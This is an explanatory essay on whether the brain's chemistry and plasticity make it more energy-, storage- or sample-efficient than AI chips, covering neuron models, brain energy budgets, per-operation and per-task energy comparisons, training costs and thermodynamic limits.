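# Whether the brain's chemistry and changing structure give it efficiencies that silicon computers lack

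## Brains, chips and the claims at issue

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that turn numbers into other numbers by passing them through many small units. The units are simplified models of neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, and networks of them underlie ChatGPT and most other well-known AI systems. The models leave out much of what real neurons do, such as signalling to one another with molecules, using energy to stay ready to fire, and growing and shedding connections throughout life. Some researchers suspect that this missing biology explains why a brain runs on about 20 watts, or why a toddler learns to speak from far less language than a chatbot needs. Others think the simplified models already include the features that matter.

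### From dendrite to axon

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries the neuron's signal away. Axons vary enormously in length, and some run from the base of the spinal cord to the big toe. A synapse is the junction where one neuron influences another. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions along the dendrite.

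A neuron spends energy before any signal arrives. As Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, describe, pumps in the cell's membrane keep sodium scarce and potassium plentiful inside the cell. The imbalance leaves the inside at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside, rather like a charged battery. When a neighbouring neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse, they bind to receptors on the dendrite and open ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through. Some transmitters push the voltage up and others hold it down. These small changes spread along the dendrites towards the cell body and combine on the way. If the voltage near the start of the axon crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-none pulse that runs down the axon and triggers the release of transmitter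 at the far end. (A minority of synapses are electrical and pass current directly.)

In the regions that handle learning and memory, one neuron may receive input from about 10,000 others. The strength of each synapse changes with use, over tens of milliseconds in some cases and minutes to days in others, which is called synaptic plasticity. Synapses can also appear or vanish, a more drastic change called structural plasticity. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread more widely and alter how large numbers of cells respond or learn. Non-neuronal cells such as astrocytes help supply the energy.

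### The point neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, added connections with adjustable strengths, so that the machine could learn. The unit in today's networks, the point neuron, is a close descendant:

h = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the incoming numbers, each wᵢ is the weight of one connection, b is a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to activate, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1, and b = −0.1, the sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the output is 0.2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −0.7, so the output is 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of many layers would do no more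 than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

Loosely, x stands for how fast the upstream neurons fire and w for the strength of a synapse. The formula omits much of the rest of the cell.

| In a living neuron | In the point neuron |
|---|---|
| Spikes arrive at particular moments, and their timing can matter | Each input is one number, with no time inside the unit |
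| Dendritic branches process signals locally before those signals meet | All inputs enter a single sum |
| Each cell has its own mix of ion channels, so some stay silent and others fire in bursts | Units in a layer usually share the same σ |
| Synapses strengthen or fade within milliseconds of use | Weights normally stay put while the model runs |
| Neuromodulators change how whole groups of cells respond | No term in the formula does this |
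| Energy supply and support cells limit activity | The unit has no energy budget |
| Connections form and disappear | The wiring normally stays as the designer laid it out |

The limits of a single artificial neuron do not necessarily limit the network, since many simple units together can do what one cannot. Modern networks also contain operations with no obvious biological counterpart. The transformer, the design behind large language models, multiplies one set of activities by another, whereas the point neuron multiplies activities by stored weights. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls multiplying activities by each other an awkward operation to build from neurons.

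### Memory, processor and training

AI chips, most of them graphics processors (GPUs), hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic in separate circuits. To compute one layer, the chip fetches the weights and the inputs, multiplies them in pairs, adds up the products, applies σ and stores the results for the next layer. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) write in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that the shared channel between memory and processor limits speed and adds to energy use.

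A layer of 10,000 units with 10,000 inputs each has 100 million weights. One pass takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions, or about 200 million floating-point operations (FLOPs). At two bytes per weight, the chip must also fetch 200 megabytes from memory, and for a single input it uses each weight only once. Engineers reduce the fetching by processing many inputs together, so that the chip uses each fetched weight many times. A synapse avoids the fetch because the structure that stores the connection's strength also applies it.

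Training sets the weights. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the cycle over a very large amount of data. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, needs only the forward calculation, and the weights stay fixed. A brain's synapses keep changing while it is in use, so it has no separate training phase.

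However, separating the weights from the hardware has a large benefit. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, wrote in the abstract for his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but that exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. A learner that exploits the quirks of one particular piece of low-power analogue hardware loses its knowledge when that hardware fails. So some of the extra energy that chips use makes it possible to copy what one machine has learned to thousands of others, which brains can't do.

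### Three claims that often run together

Arguments about the brain's advantages tend to mix three claims, each stronger than the last. The omission claim is that machine-learning models leave out real biological processes. The savings claim is that those processes save energy, storage or data. The explanation claim is that these savings are why people still do better than AI on some tasks.

Hardly anyone disputes the omission claim. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". But some omissions support neither of the other claims. For example, neurons carry several types of ion channel with overlapping jobs. Channels open and close faster in warm tissue than in cold, and the overlap helps a cell keep its electrical behaviour steady when the temperature changes. Artificial networks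 leave this out, but they don't need it because a working chip gives the same results on a cool day and a hot one. Adding overlapping channels to the software would require more arithmetic without saving energy, memory or training examples. There is also no reason to think people beat AI at some task because its units lack these channels.

The temperature example comes from Whittington and Dorrell's *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026). They use it to distinguish biological details that "constrain" the methods a brain can use from details that merely "serve" whatever method it has. They compare the second kind to doping, the addition of impurities that makes silicon usable in circuits. A computer cannot work without doping, but doping does not affect which programs it can run. Limited memory does affect this, so it counts as a constraint.

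A process can also pass the second test and fail the third. Spikes use a lot of energy, and the brain saves energy because most neurons in its cortex fire rarely. A chip without this saving can still give the same answer if its owner pays for more electricity. Supporting the explanation claim requires showing that the saving lets the brain do something AI developers cannot afford to do, or that a model improves on the task in question once it has the mechanism or an equivalent.

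### Efficient in what?

"Efficiency" also needs defining, because it can refer to three different things here. Energy efficiency is useful work per joule, which depends on whether work is counted in operations or finished tasks. A device that uses a tenth as much energy per operation but needs a hundred times as many operations uses ten times as much energy on the task. Storage density is the amount of information that fits into a given volume of tissue or chip. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

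A system can be efficient in one of these ways and not in others. A program that mastered a game from ten examples by doing a vast calculation on each would be sample-efficient but use a lot of power. A memory card stores data densely but learns nothing.

The brain's low power use and its sample efficiency, or ability to learn from few examples, may also have different causes. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, an essay in favour of borrowing from biology, attributes the low power use to sparse firing and tolerance of unreliable synapses. It attributes the sample efficiency to the genome, which directs the growth of circuits that can do useful things before the animal has had much experience. If that is right, the chemistry of signalling explains part of the brain's low power use but rather little of its sample efficiency.

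Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company SSI, thinks evolutionary inheritance explains only part of the gap. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever accepted that evolution may have helped people a great deal with vision and movement. Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people still learn them from few examples, which suggests to Sutskever that humans "might have just better machine learning, period." Quanta Magazine notes that researchers have not settled whether the comparison should count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of a brain's training, or only one lifetime.

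### What a computer can simulate

Could the brain's chemistry perform some function that silicon can never compute? Nothing in known chemistry suggests so. Chemical processes follow laws that scientists can write as equations, and a computer can follow those equations in small steps. Suppose a patch of membrane has N receptors, B of which currently hold a transmitter molecule, and the transmitter's concentration is c. Then

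dB/dt = k₁c(N − B) − k₂B

The first term is the rate at which free receptors bind molecules, and the second is the rate at which occupied receptors release them. With the invented values N = 100, B = 20, k₁c = 0.5 per millisecond and k₂ = 0.1 per millisecond, B rises at 40 − 2 = 38 per millisecond. A tenth of a millisecond later, B is about 23.8. The program then recalculates the rate and takes the next step. Shorter steps follow the equation more closely. Real molecules bind at random, which the program can imitate by drawing random numbers with the right probabilities. The same approach works for diffusion, ion flow and the growth of a spine. In principle it extends to the quantum mechanics of single molecules, but the computation needed for an exact result grows extremely fast as particles are added.

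Neuroscientists already work at several of these levels. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models ranging from simple units that sum their input and fire to equations that track individual kinds of ion channel. Simulations on large GPU clusters have approached the scale of the human brain, but with much simplified physics. The main hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains are memory capacity and the speed of links between chips, ahead of processing power.

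So a difference in hardware should show up as a difference in energy use, speed or practicality. These differences can determine whether a simulation is usable. One that runs a thousand times slower than a brain is too slow to catch a ball, and one that needs a power station can't run in a phone. Simulating a process also requires measuring it first, and measurements of most brains are sparse. The argument covers only known chemistry and what a system does, leaving open whether a simulated brain would have experiences.

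If brain chemistry explains people's edge over computers, it does so by making some computation efficient or fast enough to be worth doing. Sutskever raised this possibility, saying that human neurons may "do more compute than we think", which would make human learning harder to match. He still thought the more likely explanation was an undiscovered principle of machine learning that software could adopt.

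### Who wants more biology

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for bringing more neuroscience into AI. Its 27 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern deep learning, expect a better understanding of neural computation to reveal basic ingredients of intelligence. They care most about what animals do well, such as moving through an unpredictable world, and molecules play a small part in their argument. Chiel and colleagues propose that the basic unit of computation may be smaller than the neuron, such as a dendrite, a synapse, an ion channel or even a metabolic state. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University wants software equivalents of neuromodulators, and told Quanta Magazine that this takes no actual chemistry. Ramaswamy also warned that too much biological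 detail uses up computing power and that the field needs to find "a sweet spot".

On the other side, The Transmitter's essay on the brain's exclusive rights argues that AI took off by moving away from neuroscience, and that digital computers allow a richer range of mathematical operations than neural circuits do. Its main example is the transformer, which is good evidence that a powerful system need not resemble a brain. But this doesn't settle whether the brain's chemistry and changing structure make it more efficient, and the essay describes the transformer's energy consumption as "insatiable". In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Jonathan Page (2026) draws on the study of animals to reach a related view, that AI should adopt the functions brains evolved to perform without copying their neural design.

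Whittington and Dorrell's position is harder to classify. They suspect that ion channels, dendrites, glia and the details of plasticity rarely determine which method a brain uses to solve a problem. They make an exception for energy, because a network that must limit the energy used by its activity and connections tends to develop different, more brain-like solutions. Their subject is how to understand the brain, so even if they are right, a detail that doesn't affect the method could still greatly affect how much energy the brain uses. They describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated."

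Many researchers hold views between these camps. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, study the brain for ways to cut AI's energy use but reject copying it for its own sake. The question of which biological details a faithful copy needs is also unsettled in brain emulation, where the choice of detail matters most. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the field's central unsolved problems and expect that only experiments will resolve it.

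## Energy use in the brain and in AI chips

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest. Its power is usually put at 20 watts, which matches its glucose consumption. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute in young adults. At about 15,600 joules per gram, that is 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review, gives 17 watts.

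The human brain uses about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Whether this makes it more efficient than a computer depends on whether the comparison counts the energy used for a single operation, a finished task, or the entire process of learning.

### Where the 20 watts go

Cells can't use glucose directly, so they break it down and store some of its energy in ATP, a molecule they can use for energy. Jamadar and colleagues put the yield at 30 to 32 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose, which captures a little over half of the energy, and the rest becomes heat. Neurons use much of their ATP to run the membrane pumps that keep them electrically charged.

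Grey matter contains the cell bodies, dendrites and most synapses. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 49% of its energy use to synaptic transmission, 20% to maintaining resting voltages, 11% to general upkeep and 9% to spikes. White matter consists mainly of long axons, and 82% of its energy goes to resting voltages and upkeep.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert of the University of Virginia estimated how much of the cortex's energy goes to computing and how much to communicating the results. They counted as computation the currents that flow into a neuron as it combines its inputs before its next spike. Communication covered keeping axons charged, sending spikes along them and recycling the packets that hold transmitter. Their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, appeared in its final form in 2021. It estimates that cortical computation uses 0.1 watts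 of ATP and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. They attribute about 27% of the cortex's power to building synapses, including growing new membrane and transporting materials. If these three uses account for all of the cortex's power, building synapses takes about 1.3 watts.

These numbers are rough. In the first version of the audit, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, had twice as much power going to computation and put communication at a little over 20 times that. Lennie's figures imply about 0.3 watts for the currents that Levy and Calvert count as computation. The 49% for synaptic transmission in Jamadar and colleagues' budget is harder to square with either, though part of the gap probably comes from assumptions about how often neurons fire, since these currents grow with every extra spike. The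 split also depends on calling one process computation and another communication, when a living neuron needs both. Still, Levy and Calvert's two versions agree that moving signals takes far more energy than combining them. (They also find that neural computation uses about 10⁸ times the ideal minimum energy.)

### The small cost of concentrating

Jamadar and colleagues found that effortful, goal-directed tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or 1 watt. Marcus Raichle's 2015 review *The restless brain* gives a similar figure and credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with noticing the small increase more than 50 years earlier.

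Researchers can't easily measure ATP in a living human brain, so they track labelled glucose with PET scans and blood flow with MRI. Energy use can change much more in a single region than in the whole brain. Lennie reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. But other regions become less active during a task, which offsets some of the increase.

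An hour of hard thinking uses 20 watt-hours if the whole brain is counted, or one if only the increase due to the task is counted. The other 19 watts keep cells alive and charged, regulate the body and sustain background activity, and the brain could not take on the task without them. Jamadar and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would be slow to respond when a task arrived. Data centres also use energy to stay ready. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that about 10% of the energy behind a typical Gemini prompt went to machines that Google keeps idle in case demand rises. Counting the whole brain is the closer match to such figures, which also include upkeep, whereas counting only the increase would make the brain look 20 times more efficient.

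### Why most neurons stay quiet

Lennie calculated the energy that one spike uses in the human cortex, then worked out how many spikes the energy supply allows. An average cortical neuron sends its spikes to about 17,500 synapses, and Lennie assumed that half of them fail to release transmitter each time. Just over half of the energy goes to reversing the currents that the spike causes in receiving neurons, and a third goes to sending the spike along the axon. The total is 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, or about 0.2 nanojoules (billionths of a joule).

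Lennie subtracted the energy used for upkeep and resting voltages from the cortex's measured glucose use. The remaining energy is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one spike every six seconds. If active neurons fire 50 times a second and the others stay silent, only 1 neuron in 312 can be active at once. If neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 a second it would use more than the whole body.

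Other estimates of the average rate are higher. Lennie's method gives 0.94 spikes a second if several assumptions are changed to allow less energy per spike or a larger energy supply. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* reports an average of 4 spikes a second. Recordings from single neurons may overstate the rate, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than silent ones. All of these rates are far below 250 spikes a second, the rate at which a neuron would convey information fastest, according to Quanta Magazine.

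Firing rarely saves energy without a matching loss of information, since a silence also tells the receiving neuron something. Suppose that in each short time slot a neuron fires with probability p. It can then convey at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per slot. Suppose also that staying silent costs 1 unit of energy and firing costs another 100, so that the average cost is 1 + 100p. A neuron that fires half the time conveys 1 bit for 51 units, or about 0.02 bits per unit. One that fires 3% of the time conveys 0.19 bits for 4 units, or about 0.05 bits per unit. The quieter neuron gets about two and a half times as much information out of each unit of energy. It conveys less in any one slot, and a brain can make up for that by having more neurons.

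The 100-to-1 ratio is close to Lennie's estimate for a strong burst of spikes compared with rest. Lennie also estimates that the optimum is for about 3% of neurons to be active.

AI developers already use a version of this saving in mixture-of-experts models, where software sends each piece of input through only a few parts of a large network. Elsworth and colleagues write that this reduces computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. The method is coarser than the brain's because it switches off large blocks of weights together. On ordinary chips, individual zeros save little energy, because multiplying by zero usually takes as much energy as multiplying by any other number.

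### Energy per synaptic event and per FLOP

A common way to compare brains with chips is to divide the brain's power by the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. With 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike a second,

20 W ÷ 10¹⁴ events per second = 2 × 10⁻¹³ J = 0.2 picojoules

per event, a picojoule being a trillionth of a joule. Neither number in the denominator is well established. Lennie's tissue figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex alone. If there are that many and they receive 4 spikes a second, the energy per event falls to 0.015 picojoules. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.16 spikes a second, it rises to 1.25 picojoules. The plausible range is therefore about 80-fold.

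Taking the energy use and the spike count from the same source narrows this somewhat. Lennie estimates that the neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or 8.8 watts, and that its synapses receive about 5 × 10¹³ spikes a second, which gives 0.17 picojoules per spike received. Jan Karbowski's *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides measured glucose use by synapse counts. It puts consumption in the primate cortex at 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per synapse per second, or 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules per second. The energy per spike received depends on the firing rate, which is the biggest unknown. It is about 0.15 to 0.26 picojoules at Lennie's rate but only 0.02 to 0.04 at one spike a second.

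Energy per operation is easier to calculate for a chip. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at 700 watts and about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which works out to 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. With 8-bit numbers the chip does twice as many operations for the same power, so each takes 0.35 picojoules. The newer B300 draws up to 1,400 watts and can do about 15,000 trillion FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, or about 0.09 picojoules per operation. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, likewise puts the B300 at about a quarter of the H100's energy per operation when both run at their lowest precision.

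Simulating a point neuron takes one multiplication and one addition per input, so the B300 uses about 0.19 picojoules per connection, almost exactly the usual estimate for a synaptic event. The chip's figure is a best case because it assumes peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach, and leaves out the cooling and the rest of the server. The brain's figure includes all of its overheads. Based on Lennie's figure for the energy used per spike, the signalling itself takes only about 0.01 picojoules of ATP per synapse, and the rest goes to upkeep and maintaining resting voltages.

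A deeper problem with the comparison is that a synaptic event and a FLOP are different kinds of work. Reproducing the timing of a synapse's current, the dendrite's effect on it and any change in the synapse's strength could take hundreds of FLOPs. But a neuron may need many spikes to convey a fairly precise number, which an artificial network passes along in one step. If spikes arrive at random, a receiver has to count about 100 of them to estimate the rate to within 10%. By that reckoning, one multiplication on a chip does the work of 100 synaptic events, which together use 20 picojoules.

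The number of FLOPs equivalent to one synaptic event depends on which details of the event matter to the task. Until that is known, comparisons of energy per operation can't show whether brains or chips are more efficient. They do make it hard to argue that chips are less efficient because their arithmetic wastes energy.

### The cost of moving data

Chips use most of their energy moving data rather than computing with it. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Fetching the same two numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules (1.3 million femtojoules), roughly 64,000 times as much. A fetch has to charge long wires between chips, whereas an addition happens within a small area of one chip.

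The layer in the earlier example has 100 million weights of two bytes each. Fetching weights uses about 0.16 nanojoules per byte, based on Wu and colleagues' figures, so reading the whole layer uses about 33 millijoules. For a single input, the layer's 200 million FLOPs use only 0.14 millijoules on an H100, so fetching the weights uses more than 200 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Data centres avoid most of this by batching, which spreads each fetch over many users' inputs. If the batch holds B inputs, the energy for each one is

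E = 33/B + 0.14 millijoules.

A batch of 100 reduces E from 33 millijoules to 0.47, and a batch of 1,000 reduces it to 0.17. Per connection, a batch of 1,000 uses 1.7 picojoules, compared with 330 for a batch of one. The real gap is smaller because AI chips keep their memory very close to the processor and can use less energy to fetch data than these general figures suggest. Using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones also saves energy, because the chip fetches only a quarter as much data for each weight.

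The brain cannot save energy by batching, because it handles only one person's experience at a time. It still runs on 20 watts because each synapse holds its own weight. Storing weights this way therefore saves the most energy where batching is impossible, as in a robot or a phone that serves one person. Neuromorphic chips are designed to save energy in the same way, by keeping memory where the calculation happens.

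Larger batches may also make users wait longer for an answer. Some data also belongs to only one conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token, or word fragment, it has read, and looks them up again as it writes each new one. These results can't be used for other users' prompts, so batching doesn't spread the energy used to read them across users. This matters a great deal for an AI agent that works for hours, though little for a short chat.

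Like the chip, the brain uses more energy to move data than to compute, as Levy and Calvert's 35-to-1 ratio shows. Their ratio covers everything the cortex does, while the chip's 64,000-to-1 ratio compares one trip to memory with one addition, in the worst case. The two ratios therefore don't show that the brain is nearly 2,000 times better at moving data.

### Energy per finished task

Comparing energy use per finished task avoids having to convert synaptic events into FLOPs. Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity that Google's data centres used for the Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours, of which the AI chips used 0.14, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines about 0.02, and cooling and other overhead about 0.02. The same energy would run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds.

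Google calculated this median by ranking its models by their average energy per prompt and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Unusually long or difficult prompts can use far more energy.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) covers a wider range of work. It collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusts them to include the same parts of the data centre. The times in this table are the energy divided by 20 watts.

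| Task | AI energy (Wh) | Running time of a 20 W brain |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an image | 0.0079 | 1.4 seconds |
| Detect the objects in an image | 0.043 | 8 seconds |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute |
| Generate one image | 1.2 | 3.6 minutes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 | 6 hours |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 4.5 days |

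People recognise objects in well under a second, so the brain uses less energy than AI for the tasks in the first two rows. The AI values in those rows come from a single set of measurements published in 2024, and a model built for efficiency could use less energy. AI uses less energy for writing, because a short chat answer runs to a few hundred words, which most people would need several minutes just to type. It also uses less for making pictures, unless a rough sketch is enough.

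The comparison is less clear for answers from reasoning models. Bahi gives a range of 1.1 to 34 watt-hours per answer, which the brain would use in 3 minutes to 1.7 hours. Of the 10 estimates behind the middle value, 9 come from one modelling study. The brain uses less energy than the model on a puzzle that a person can solve in two minutes, but more on one that takes an afternoon.

Long agent tasks use the most energy, but the evidence about them is the most limited. Bahi's figures rest largely on two analysts' records of their own use. One is Zeke Hausfather, the climate scientist who wrote The Climate Brink's article. Over eight weeks in 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion processed tokens. About 96% of these tokens were already processed text that the agent reread from memory, and only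 0.4% were new output. Hausfather's best estimate of the energy used is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a plausible range of 60 to 290.

Nobody outside the company knows how much energy each token takes, so an estimate like this depends on assumptions about how much energy rereading uses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) separates reread tokens from fresh ones. Its energy estimate was about 25 times that of EcoLogits, a widely used tool, for the same coding work. Starting each task with an empty memory would have cut the estimate by about 60%. Much of an agent's energy use therefore comes from how developers set it up, and they can reduce it without changing the chips.

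Researchers can directly measure the energy use of AI agents that run on small local machines. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent attempted engineering problems on a single device that drew an average of 25 to 34 watts, not much more than a brain. The twelve measured attempts used 42 to 102 watt-hours each, with a median of 79, or about what a brain uses in 4 hours. As with a person thinking, the device's power hardly changed during a run, so the energy used depended almost entirely on how long the run lasted.

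*AgentStop* (2026) measured a smaller agent that tried to fix software problems on consumer hardware. Each failed run used about 3 watt-hours, which is what the brain uses in 9 minutes. A fair count has to include such failures, because an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts uses, on average, twice the energy of one attempt for each problem it solves.

A person's brain uses less energy than a 150-watt-hour agent task if the person can finish the same work in less than 7.5 hours. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts at rest, lowers that limit to an hour and a half. At 150 watt-hours, an agent therefore uses less energy than a programmer if it does the programmer's full day of work, but far more if it only changes a few lines of code.

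These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models. At the start of that year, the median prompt had used about 8 watt-hours, or what the brain uses in 24 minutes. Meanwhile, users have moved from short questions to agents, which can use hundreds of times as much energy per request.

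### Twenty years of learning

Neither side starts out able to do these tasks. A brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours.

This pays for everything the brain does in that time, including sleep and keeping the body running, so it overstates the cost of learning.

Companies seldom publish how much energy they used to train their leading models, and Elsworth and colleagues leave training out of their figures. Meta published enough to estimate it for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, as much as 6,200 brains use in 20 years. The estimate covers only the chips in the final training run, not cooling, the rest of the servers or earlier experiments. Newer models have used considerably more computation. Ten times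 as much computation on the same chips would use about 216,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 62,000 brains use in 20 years.

For a single learner, the brain uses thousands of times less energy to learn than a language model uses in training. This is the brain's clearest advantage in any of these comparisons, and uncertainty about firing rates or FLOPs doesn't affect it. But it is little evidence that the brain's chemistry is more efficient. Training uses so much energy partly because a language model processes far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and a learner that needed fewer examples would save energy on any hardware.

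Developers can train a model once and then copy it, as Hinton pointed out, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If 100 million people use the larger model, each one's share of the training energy is about 2.2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for four and a half days. Llama 3.1 405B needs only about 6,200 users before the energy per user falls below that of one 20-year education. Dividing the energy this way makes sense for a shared tool but less sense for judging how well the machine learns, because additional users don't add to what the model has learned. Developers also have to use energy for training again whenever they replace a model, while a person keeps learning on the same 20 watts.

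For heavy users, running a model takes more energy than their share of training it. Hausfather's coding agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, so they passed the 2.2-kilowatt-hour training share within the first day. At that rate, they use about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year and would take a little over three years to use as much energy as a brain does in its first twenty years.

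## How close brains and chips come to physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which is the same for cells and silicon. Comparing a brain or a chip with this minimum should show how much each could improve. Published estimates for the brain range from 1.26 to about 100 million times the minimum, mostly because researchers disagree about what the brain computes.

### The Landauer limit

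A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the bit and its surroundings together can't lose possible states. The surroundings therefore have to gain some, which means they take up heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that each erased bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is

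1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit is only about 5% lower at room temperature than at body temperature, so a brain's warmth makes little difference. The heat is so small that physicists took more than 50 years to measure it. They did so by tracking a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells created by a laser (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. A program that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 loses information, because 2 and 6 also make 8.

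Even one molecule of ATP, which powers brain cells, supplies about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, enough to erase 28 bits at the limit. By Lennie's figures, a cortical spike uses enough ATP to erase nearly 70 billion bits, or more than 3 million for each synapse it reaches. A signal at a synapse typically involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and 100,000 ions.

Experiments on blowflies also suggest a large gap. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the cost of one bit of visual information as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, "or equivalently" 10,000 ATP molecules. The two figures differ by a factor of about 60, but even the ATP figure, which is the smaller, is 280,000 times the Landauer limit.

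### Cannell's argument that the brain is near its limit

Jacob Cannell reached a very different conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Cannell wanted to know how far AI could surpass people through better hardware. If the brain used a million times more energy than it needed to, hardware could keep improving long after AI matched the brain.

Heat jostles the parts of any computer, and this noise would make a bit held by an energy close to the Landauer limit wrong about half the time. Cannell puts the error rate at 1% for a bit held with 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) and close to zero at 1 electronvolt, which is about 54 times the limit. Ordinary computers turn all of this energy into heat when they switch a bit, so Cannell treats 0.1 to 1 electronvolt as the practical minimum per switch.

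Signals also have to travel. Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the minimum energy to pass a bit to the next. This predicts 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what wires in real chips use. The brain has roughly a billion metres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If they carry 10 bits a second at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, they need

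10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

The remaining premise is that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, and that the number of ions crossing the membrane represents the result. If N ions cross on average, the number varies randomly by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8 bits of precision, therefore takes roughly 256² = 65,536 ions. Cannell's figure is about 100,000, which matches estimates for real synapses. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, a multiplication using 100,000 ions needs 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and all the brain's synapses together need about 0.1 to 1 watt.

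Cannell assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size and type. The result depends heavily on the figure of 8-bit precision. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits. By the same reasoning, 5 bits would take only 32² = 1,024 ions, or 1/64 of the energy needed for 8 bits. Cannell argues that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

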